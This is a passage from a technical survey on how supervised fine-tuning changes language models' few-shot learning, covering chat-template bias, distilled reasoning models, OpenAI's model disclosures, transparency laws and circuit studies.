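General instruction tuning may instead teach a model to pay less attention to what the user provides. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model about that sentence. They compared eight open-weight base models with their instruct versions, which they ran with and without a chat template.

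With the template, most of the instruct models recalled the hidden sentence less well than the base models did, and removing the template recovered much of the loss. In the model with the largest loss, recall fell from 100% before post-training to 84.7% with the template, but only to 99.3% without it. The ability was evidently still in the weights, whereas in the linear analysis, full fine-tuning removes the weights that the ability depends on.

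The researchers also measured attention as the model began its answer. Adding a template shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's text in every model. They measured this in the attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) that gave the user's text the most weight without a template. A head chosen for its high score in one condition will tend to score lower in another, so this measurement probably exaggerates the shift. Attention to the user's text also fell in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that still found the sentence every time.

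An intervention gives better evidence that attention matters. In selected heads, the researchers reduced the attention weights on everything except the user's text. Recall in Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, which closed just under half of the gap to the 95.8% it reaches without a template. The model's score on DROP, which requires calculation as well as retrieval, fell slightly.

They suspect the bias comes from training items the model can answer from memory. By their attention-based measure, only 10% to 23% of instructions in three public datasets depended on the user's text. The 2025 version of *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* likewise traces the bias to responses that make little use of the user's instruction.

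Their remedy is to mark the context-dependent training prompts with a special token, which a user can add later when the answer should come from the prompt. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, the token raised recall from 33.8% to 70.1%. Accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 76.8% to 79.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.49 to 5.74. Results varied with the dataset, and recall in the same base model fell slightly after training on UltraChat.

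These last experiments used only SFT, but they compared two kinds of it without including the base model's scores. The comparison with base models used released instruct versions, whose other post-training may have contributed to the loss. The study also didn't test few-shot learning. Examples in a chat prompt are usually part of the user's text, so the bias could weaken their influence, but the study's task was finding a hidden sentence, which is easier than inferring a rule from labelled examples.

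### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when the same fine-tuned model takes a few-shot test under different conditions.

| Change to the test | Query-key weights damaged | Output format too fixed | Bias from the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare probabilities of allowed answers instead of generating text | Loss remains | Loss mostly disappears | Loss remains |
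| Remove the chat template | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss mostly disappears |
| Restore the base model's query and key weights | Loss shrinks | Loss remains | Loss may shrink |

The last test cannot distinguish the first explanation from the third, because query and key weights also control how a model responds to a template, so it needs to be combined with the second test. Restoring old weights can also damage a model, since the rest of the model has adapted to the new ones, so a control should restore a similar number of other weights.

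He and Hu (2026) ran something close to the first test in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 5,000 steps on a mixture of instruction data, then gave it classification tasks with arbitrary labels. Their score was accuracy with correctly labelled examples minus accuracy with swapped labels. They compared only the probabilities of the two labels, so a tendency to answer in the wrong format could not lower the score.

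| Parts of the model updated | Gap between correct and swapped labels (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6 |
| Everything except attention | 30.2 |
| Attention, but not the MLP blocks | 27.5 |
| Everything | 18.8 |

MLP blocks process each token separately, between the attention steps. The drop after full fine-tuning suggests that some models become less responsive to labels, apart from any problem with format, although the 95% intervals for 30.6 and 18.8 overlap slightly. The ability survived when attention was frozen, as expected from the linear analysis, but updating attention without the MLP blocks caused a drop of only about three points. Changes to attention alone therefore don't seem to account for the drop after full fine-tuning. He and Hu did not test the value matrix separately.

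The timing of a loss may also help identify its cause. Format specialisation appeared within a few hundred steps. *Context-Parametric Inversion* reports that reliance on the prompt first increased during instruction tuning and then declined, in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on several datasets. A loss that begins only after an initial improvement is hard to attribute to early format learning.

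Attention measurements alone cannot settle the question. In another run, He and Hu trained the model to make its attention differ as much as possible between correct and mismatched examples. The difference nearly reached its mathematical maximum, but MMLU accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.9%. On a question-answering test, correct examples still gave no advantage over mismatched ones, although the other fine-tuned models had shown almost none either. With arbitrary labels, the same model had the largest gap of all, 35.2 points. Much of its attention had moved to formatting and the text of the examples rather than their labels.

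## Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, often for thousands of tokens, before answering. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, but they can also use SFT to train a smaller model on reasoning traces written by a stronger one, a method called distillation. Several studies have found that distilled models do worse when the prompt includes solved examples.

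### How distillation works

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it built the training set for its distilled models:

1. It took a checkpoint of R1 from partway through training, after the first large round of reinforcement learning.
2. The checkpoint answered each reasoning question several times.
3. DeepSeek discarded the wrong answers, along with working that was hard to read, such as text in mixed languages. About 600,000 items remained.
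4. It added about 200,000 items on writing, translation and other tasks, some of them from the SFT data of an earlier model.

The final set had 804,745 items, compared with 1,000 in LIMA. The items averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on this set for two or three epochs.

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the written working and $a$ the final answer. The loss for one item is

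$$-\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z),$$

which is the ordinary SFT loss with a very long response. Reinforcement learning works differently. When DeepSeek trained R1, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's weight in the update was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and four of the 16 are right, the right answers get a weight of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

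A distilled model is trained on text from a stronger model, not on its own attempts, and its loss contains no reward. The stronger model's reinforcement learning affects only which text is in the dataset, so the training would be identical if people had written the same text by hand. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also classifies these models as products of supervised distillation.

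This kind of SFT can be very effective. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without distillation.

DeepSeek gave the distilled models no reinforcement learning, so the effects of SFT are easier to isolate in them than in most released models. One exception is the 70B Llama model, which started from an instruct version. The training prompts seem to have contained few or no solved examples. Nearly all the items are single exchanges, and the three that DeepSeek prints (a maths problem, a programming exercise and a request for a poem) contain no solved examples. As in much instruction tuning, the loss therefore does little to directly train the model to use examples.

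### Falling accuracy with more examples

DeepSeek reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, but gives no scores to support this. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, measured the effect in distilled models. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the answer options so that the models had to produce their own answers. They compared three styles of example:

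- minimal, with only a question and its final answer;
- concise, with a short, direct solution written by a person;
- explanatory, with a long solution written by a reasoning model, including its checks and false starts.

In the distilled 7B Qwen model, accuracy fell with each added example in all three styles, and it fell most with minimal examples. Xiong and colleagues show these results only as a plot, but they list scores for three larger models.

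They also turned each model's written reasoning into a graph. DeepSeek-V3 grouped the text into steps, then classified each pair of steps by whether the earlier one supported, contradicted or was unrelated to the later one. In the table, "branching" is the share of steps linked to more than one later step. The Llama and 14B Qwen models are distilled from R1, but Qwen3-32B is not.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Average steps | Branching |
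|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | none | 44.5 | 11.6 | 0.564 |
| | concise | 41.2 | 8.6 | 0.252 |
| | explanatory | 32.7 | 10.8 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-14B | none | 51.8 | 15.8 | 0.612 |
| | concise | 48.5 | 12.2 | 0.264 |
| | explanatory | 45.3 | 14.2 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 56.2 | 19.0 | 0.835 |
| | concise | 53.7 | 15.6 | 0.529 |
| | explanatory | 50.1 | 18.0 | 0.283 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The smaller drops could be due to chance, but accuracy fell in all six comparisons.

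Examples also made the models write less, which might explain the drop in accuracy if hard questions need long reasoning. Xiong and colleagues think length is only part of the explanation, and the table supports them. Explanatory examples led to more steps than concise ones in every model, but lower accuracy.

They put more weight on the structure of the reasoning. The models explored several lines of thought and brought them together when they had no examples, but seemed to imitate the demonstrated solution and reason in a straighter line when they were given some. Branching correlated with accuracy at 0.67, but this correlation includes models of different strengths, and stronger models may simply branch more. Structure also doesn't explain the largest loss in the table. In Llama-8B, concise examples more than halved branching and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Explanatory examples barely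 reduced branching any further, yet accuracy fell by another 8.5 points.

### Examples from the same teacher

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, made it less likely that the examples did harm because they were unlike the models' training data or irrelevant to the question. For each test question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put R1's own working for those in the prompt. They tested distilled Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and three small Qwen3 models.

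Accuracy still fell in every model. On AIME 2025, one example lowered it by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 6% loss is about two problems.

Wang, Liang and colleagues propose two causes. A model may treat a similar question as the same question and copy steps from the example, or it may fail to work out which part of the method carries over. Their main illustration of copying is weaker than they suggest. The example problem splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The test problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18, though the researchers treat this as a misapplied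 shortcut. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible only if both are 18. The model may still have reached this step for a bad reason.

An experiment gives better evidence. With examples $D$ in the prompt, the probability of a response is

$$p(z, a \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(a \mid x, z, D),$$

so the examples can affect both the working and the final answer. The researchers let the model write its working with an example in view, then removed the example before it answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but still lower than with no example at all. The rest of the harm must therefore have come through the working.

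They then had the model compare the example with the new question, note which techniques applied, and solve the question from those notes without seeing the example's working. With a self-correction stage added, this raised the distilled 7B model's accuracy by 12.0 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with answering directly. The examples evidently contained something useful that the model did not extract from an ordinary few-shot prompt. However, some of the gain may come from the self-correction, which can help without any examples.

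*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) is more favourable to shorter working. It reports that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for or demonstrates step-by-step reasoning, cut excessive reflection in reasoning models by about 90% in some cases, and that one worked example consistently does better than several. Shorter working could help when a model keeps rechecking a correct answer, but hurt when it needs to explore.

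### Similar losses in other models

Xiong and colleagues and Wang, Liang and colleagues tested each model with and without examples, but they did not run the same test on the models that DeepSeek started from. The distilled 7B model, for instance, began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which might also do worse with examples. The two groups' results therefore don't show that fine-tuning on reasoning traces caused the drop in performance.

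Some evidence suggests that it is not the only cause. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that recent strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series did no better at mathematics with worked examples than with a zero-shot request for reasoning. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) changed the inputs of correct examples while keeping their answers correct. This lowered the accuracy of several model families on sentiment classification, sometimes below the zero-shot score. The paper attributes the harm to a mismatch between the kind of input in the examples and the kind in the question.

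The effect also depends on how well a model does without examples. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 non-reasoning models on conclusions that normally hold but allow exceptions. For example, "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies, unless Tweety is a penguin. The models answered only "yes" or "no".

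Few-shot prompts raised scores by an average of 14.6 points for the ten models that scored below 60% without examples, and by 1.6 points for the 18 that scored above 75%. Llama 2 Chat 7B rose from 51.2% to 79.9%, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 96.5% to 89.7%. Models near the top had little room to improve, so their small gains do not show that they ignored the examples. Low scores also do not necessarily mean weak reasoning. Code Llama 34B scored 6.5% without examples on questions where guessing would get 50%, so it must have systematically given the wrong response. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that examples help weaker models partly by clarifying what kind of inference the question requires.

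*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including two reasoning models. Each prompt described a football shoot-out and asked who won. Some versions changed the rules, for instance by awarding points for misses. Few-shot prompts added three solved questions with the same rules. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "cheap" and "expensive" models are non-reasoning models, which the paper groups by price.

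| Models | Normal rules: zero-shot | Normal rules: few-shot | Points for misses: zero-shot | Points for misses: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 98.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 90.6 |
| Expensive | 93.7 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 91.0 |

The expensive models lost far more than the reasoning models. But with points for misses, the reasoning models lost 9 percentage points and the cheap models lost 5. Individual models also varied widely. Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7% with points for misses, while Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 96% to 100%.

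The few-shot questions were harder than the zero-shot questions overall. The researchers took them from the half of the zero-shot questions that models had answered worst, which exaggerates the harm from examples. This is less of a problem for the reasoning models, which got every zero-shot question right. If they received the same questions as the other models, the harder selection cannot explain their losses. Albright and colleagues do not know why the examples hurt, but they suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with the prompt format.

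### Rules found only in the examples

The football prompts state the rules in full, so a model can solve the problem without examples. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, does not state the rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer how each input became its output, then apply the same change to a new grid. The following is a much easier puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours:

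```
Input      Output
2 0 0      0 0 2
0 0 5      5 0 0

0 7 7      7 7 0
3 0 0      0 0 3

4 0 1      ?
0 6 0
```

The rule is to reverse each row, so the answer has 1 0 4 above 0 6 0. Without the first two pairs, nothing would indicate what to do with the last grid, so nearly all of a model's score must come from using the examples. The colours also have little meaning of their own, which makes the puzzles more like the tests with arbitrary labels than the tests with flipped labels.

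In a May 2025 paper on the benchmark, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a verified score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses on GPQA and AIME are therefore not evidence that post-trained models in general cannot learn a new rule from a few examples.

But the rise cannot be attributed to SFT, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full training recipe for either model and both reason at length before answering. A model that writes out its working can propose a rule, check it against every pair and try another if that rule fails. The score reflects the combined effect of pretraining, all stages of post-training and the computation used on each puzzle. Isolating the effect of SFT would require testing a base model and the same model after only SFT, on the same puzzles and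 with the same limit on reasoning.

### Developers' advice on examples

DeepSeek recommends that R1 users describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without giving examples. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series reasoning models. This advice is narrower because it still allows examples that leave out the reasoning steps. For the distilled 7B Qwen model, however, minimal examples without reasoning steps did the most harm.

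DeepSeek's own practice was more mixed than its advice. *DeepSeek-R1* lists R1's score of 92.2 on the reading test DROP as a three-shot result, higher than the scores for DeepSeek-V3 and its base model. When preparing training data for R1, DeepSeek also used few-shot prompts to make DeepSeek-V3 write short, well-organised answers to simple sums.

The advice to leave out examples makes most sense when a user can state the task and the format in words. When a rule is easier to show than to describe, as in the grid puzzles, a zero-shot prompt may leave out information the model needs.

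## What developers disclose about fine-tuning

To attribute a change in few-shot learning to SFT, a researcher has to know what the model was like before SFT and what the developer did to it. Companies that sell models often withhold one or both. OpenAI's 2022 models, for example, caused confusion because the company published a detailed paper on its training method, then sold differently trained models under the same name.

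### The InstructGPT paper and the models on sale

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, describes OpenAI's training data in some detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and ranked outputs to train a reward model. It used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Many prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in a web interface. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered personal information out of the training set.

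The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

OpenAI also sold InstructGPT models through its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) dates the release of code-davinci-002 to 15 March 2022, less than two weeks after the InstructGPT paper. It lists text-davinci-003 as the text model released the same day, probably a mistake for text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 came out that November.

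Many people assumed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method. OpenAI had written in a side note to a blog post that the API models used "a similar but slightly different training method", and had promised to describe it later. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author had missed the note. The author had spent months attributing the model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

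OpenAI cleared up part of this around the end of November 2022, in a web page called "Model index for researchers". It has since removed the page, but others copied much of the text. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the training methods of two models, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same methods and adds which model each one came from. Text from a later version survives on scuttle.klotz.me, a bookmarking site, and in Chinese translation on cfanz.cn. The copies agree on the main points:

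| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | none (the GPT-3 base model) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | – | none (a base model for text and code) |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning with a reward model |

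OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME (short for "feedback made easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on outputs from OpenAI's models that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. People's preferences therefore shaped the model's training data, even though it had only supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose that earlier models give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, and that a contractor gives this answer the top rating with probability $r(x, y)$. The answers that remain after the selection then follow the distribution

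$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, r(x, y')}.$$

If half the answers are short and half are long, and contractors give the top rating to 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, three quarters of the top-rated answers are long. SFT on those answers makes the model more likely to write long answers, even without a reward model.

Fine-tuning on the selected outputs could also pass on the effects of reinforcement learning, as happens when a developer distils a reasoning model. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, which models had produced the outputs. He answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. His answer does not establish whether any of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

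The translated index lists davinci-instruct-beta as the API model closest to the paper's largest SFT model. No API model closely matched the largest InstructGPT model, which was used for the 85% and 71% figures, so customers could not repeat those comparisons. OpenAI also warned that it used the best data available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have had different data.

### Effects on research

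Jerry Wei and colleagues tested how instruction tuning changes the way models handle flipped and arbitrary labels. They compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM but chose not to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, because they could not determine whether instruction tuning was the only difference between those two model families, or even whether the base models were the same.

The researchers were right to be cautious. They had put text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 in one "InstructGPT" family, but according to OpenAI, the first came from the original GPT-3 and the second from code-davinci-002. Because code-davinci-002 had been trained on a great deal of computer code, a difference between the two models could come from the change of base model.

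Based on the index, a better comparison would have been between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested both models but placed them in separate families. Comparing the two would have shown the effect of FeedME as a whole, if OpenAI's description was complete, but not which part of the FeedME data was responsible.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* tested code-davinci-002 on 100 samples and text-davinci-002 on 1,000. Because the first sample is so small, a difference of less than about 10 points between the two models on one dataset could plausibly be due to chance.

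*Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), wrongly groups code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 as a model with supervised instruction tuning only. OpenAI's index described code-davinci-002 as a base model, and the survey gives no evidence against this. Readers who accept the survey's grouping would think that comparing the two models means comparing two instruction-tuned models, and could greatly underestimate the effect of instruction tuning.

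In December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot published an essay that tried to trace these models' abilities to stages of training. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability* lists a trade-off between in-context learning and instruction tuning among the essay's themes, and adds that code-davinci-002 very likely did not start from the original GPT-3. We can learn about instruction tuning from a trade-off seen in these models only if we have correctly identified which model each one was trained from.

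Nobody outside OpenAI can now run text-davinci-002 to settle such questions. In its 2023 announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told developers using the model to switch to a newer one by 4 January 2024. OpenAI would automatically switch applications that used the base model "davinci" to davinci-002, so the same program could produce results from two different models. Despite having nearly the same name as text-davinci-002, davinci-002 is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions.

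### What an outsider needs to know

The last column of the table below shows how much OpenAI's index revealed about text-davinci-002.

| Fact | What it would settle | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact base checkpoint | Whether the two models differ only in post-training | Named, but weights not released |
| Training data | Whether the model had seen the test tasks, or prompts with solved examples | Two kinds of data named |
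| Mixture proportions | Whether few-shot prompts were common enough to matter | Not given |
| Prompt template | Whether a loss comes from testing in an unfamiliar format | Not given |
| Loss masking | Whether labels inside the prompt were training targets | Not given |
| Hyperparameters, such as learning rate and number of steps | Whether a small effect could be due to light training | Not given |
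| Checkpoint after each stage | Which stage caused the change | Some sold as separate models |

The proportions of different kinds of prompt in a fine-tuning dataset are easy to overlook. For the first InstructGPT models, contractors wrote three kinds: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several solved examples, and tasks based on what customers on the waiting list wanted to do. The main text of the InstructGPT paper doesn't give the number of each. The model would have trained on 1,300 few-shot prompts if a tenth of the 13,000 SFT prompts had contained examples, but on only 13 if one in a thousand had. A change in its few-shot learning would need a different explanation in the second case.

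The paper breaks down customers' prompts in the reward-model data by use, with writing tasks making up 45.6% and classification 3.5%. Because these figures are for the reward-model data, readers can't use them to work out how many SFT prompts were few-shot classification tasks.

OpenAI could test the effect of fine-tuning data directly because it had the base model. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, and both versions did slightly worse on customers' prompts than its own SFT model. All three models started from GPT-3, so the choice of fine-tuning data is a plausible cause of the difference. Outsiders who compared text-davinci-002 with FLAN would have been comparing models that differed in base model, data and training settings.

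Stage checkpoints are the most useful item for locating a change, because they allow the total difference between base and final scores to be split up:

$$S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{base}} = (S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{SFT}}) + (S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{pref}}).$$

Here, $S_{\text{SFT}}$ and $S_{\text{pref}}$ are the scores after SFT and after preference training. A researcher can measure all four scores without knowing anything about the data, as long as the prompts and scoring stay the same. To learn why SFT changed the score, the researcher also needs the data and settings, and usually has to repeat the training with one thing changed. Even published data can mislead, because reading them may not make clear what a model learns from them.

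### Open recipes and stage checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released nearly everything on the list for Tülu 3's post-training: the training data, the mixture proportions, the code, the hyperparameters, and checkpoints after SFT, after preference training and at the end. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose weights are public.

Ai2 also published scores by stage, several of them from few-shot tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K with eight examples rose at each of the two stages after SFT. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the score with three examples was highest after SFT and slightly lower in the final model. Comparing only the base and final models would not have shown this decline. Anyone can also run the Llama base model on the same prompts to measure the effect of SFT itself.

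Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, has released a book with an accompanying library for comparing outputs from different stages of post-training. These comparisons can help show at which stage a change in behaviour appears.

Tülu 3 is open only from the base model onward, because its base model is Llama and Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 also published the pretraining data and checkpoints from pretraining and each later stage. It also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If a change in few-shot learning also appears in those versions, SFT isn't necessary to produce it.

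Results from an open recipe such as Tülu 3 come from one set of data and one family of models, so they may not hold for a commercial model trained on a different mixture. Many of Tülu 3's training responses also came from other companies' models, whose own training is not public.

### Instruction data in pretraining

A full set of checkpoints also helps because developers now often add instruction data before post-training begins and still call the result a base model. Towards the end of pretraining, they commonly switch to a smaller mixture of higher-quality text, a stage often called midtraining. Ai2 included FLAN data in this mixture for OLMo 2, and instructions and reasoning traces for Olmo 3. Alibaba reported as early as 2023 that it had included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining data.

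This makes the effect of instruction data look smaller. Let $S_0$ be the score before the instruction data enter, and $S_{\text{base}}$ the score of the released base model. Then

$$S_{\text{instruct}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{base}} - S_0) + (S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}).$$

Comparing a released base model with its instruct version measures only the change from post-training. In an invented example, a zero-shot score is 50 before midtraining, 58 in the base model and 60 in the instruct model. The comparison shows the two points gained in post-training but misses the eight gained in midtraining, some of which may also come from instruction data. In the tests by İrsoy and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B scored 55.7 as a base model and 55.4 as an instruct model. This small gap doesn't show that instruction data had little effect, because both versions had trained on some.

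The training signal may differ as well, since developers usually mask the prompt in SFT but not in pretraining.

A base model can also pick up instruct-style text by accident, since chatbots' answers are now all over the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses davinci-002 as its most important base model because newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on the outputs of other language models. The training data of davinci-002 end in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. However, the model is old and has no matching instruct version.

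### Disclosure in 2026

The best-known measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. New companies and stricter questions may explain some of the fall, but the researchers found companies especially secretive about training data. The index also gives points for topics such as usage policies, so outsiders may still be unable to reconstruct a high-scoring developer's fine-tuning.

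Two laws now require some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The summary must cover all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Developers must also describe any synthetic data and identify the models that generated it, which could reveal the teacher of a distilled model. But they only have to give the amount of data in broad ranges, and they don't have to separate SFT data from the rest.

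The Act also requires technical documentation on training methods and design choices. Developers must give it to the regulator on request, but they don't have to publish it.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning. The summary must cover the sources of the data, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It would have covered text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had already withdrawn that model.

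These laws mainly serve copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data may be in the training set. A developer could comply with both without disclosing its mixture proportions, template, loss masking or learning rate, and without releasing any checkpoints.

### Reasons for withholding

Competition is the strongest reason for developers to withhold details of fine-tuning. Good fine-tuning data are expensive to produce, and a rival could use a published method to catch up. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the model's size, data and training method. But a developer can publish useful measurements without publishing its method. The InstructGPT paper, for example, gives few-shot scores by training stage, although OpenAI released none of the models' weights. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's tests and can't run new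 ones.

Privacy is a poor reason to withhold summary facts about real users' prompts, though it is a serious objection to releasing the prompts themselves, which may mention users' health, their employers or other people. OpenAI, for example, published the number of its customers' prompts and the kinds of task they contained, and illustrated them with fictional prompts based on real usage.

Licences can forbid a developer to share purchased data and may require it to keep the seller's name secret, but they rarely prevent the developer from saying whether it masked the prompt or how many training items contained few-shot examples. Some developers may also fear that a detailed list of sources would invite copyright claims, though copyright holders would see the possibility of such claims as a reason for disclosure.

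The argument from misuse applies mainly to safety training. Someone who knew exactly which dangerous requests were in the fine-tuning data could look for ones that were missing, and a checkpoint from before safety training might answer requests that the final model refuses. A developer could leave the dangerous requests out of what it publishes and give vetted researchers supervised access to the early checkpoints. Disclosing a chat template or the share of training prompts that contained solved examples poses a much less obvious risk.

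## Whether fine-tuning rebuilds or reuses internal mechanisms

When the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model are public, researchers can compare how the two models produce their answers, as well as how often the answers are right. A drop in few-shot scores may be easy to reverse if the tuned model still has the base model's mechanisms for using examples, but could require much more training to reverse if fine-tuning has replaced them.

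### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads, that work together to do a task. Researchers find circuits mainly by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what causes an output.

Take the prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the". A researcher runs the model on this prompt, then on a second prompt that asks about Box Q instead. She then repeats the first run with the output of one attention head copied from the second. The head's effect is

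$$p_{\text{patched}}(\text{computer}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{computer}).$$

If the probability rises sharply, the head carries information that affects which object the model names. A difference in the head's activations between the two prompts alone would not show this, because the rest of the model might not use it.

Researchers also test a circuit by running it alone. They replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average over many prompts, then check whether the model can still do the task.

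### Entity tracking

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used prompts like this one, with seven boxes, to compare LLaMA-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B. Some heads detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass the position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name. When the researchers patched in position information from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

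They then ran the same 72 heads alone in each fine-tuned model. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 0.14.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | LLaMA-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | chatbot conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

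Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero, so the tuned models clearly still use the old circuit. Prakash and colleagues report that this circuit recovers 88% to 89% of the performance of Goat and FLoat, but the base model already had 80% of that performance. The old circuit accounts for seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added in Goat, and six of the 16 in FLoat. The full circuits in these two models have 175 heads and contain most of the original one. The added heads do the same kinds of work as the old ones, so the researchers describe the change as an enhancement.

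The researchers also patched between models, copying a head's output from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA-7B on the same prompt. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised LLaMA-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. This is limited evidence of reuse, because those heads output the answer itself, so the patch mostly inserts the tuned model's answer into LLaMA-7B. Copying the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. This is better evidence, because LLaMA-7B's own later heads had to turn the position into an answer.

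All three tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, so other kinds of post-training can't explain the results. But the study covers only one task, looking up a stated fact, which is easier than inferring a rule from examples. Vicuna, the only model tuned on conversations, hardly improved at the task.

### Changes that can be removed

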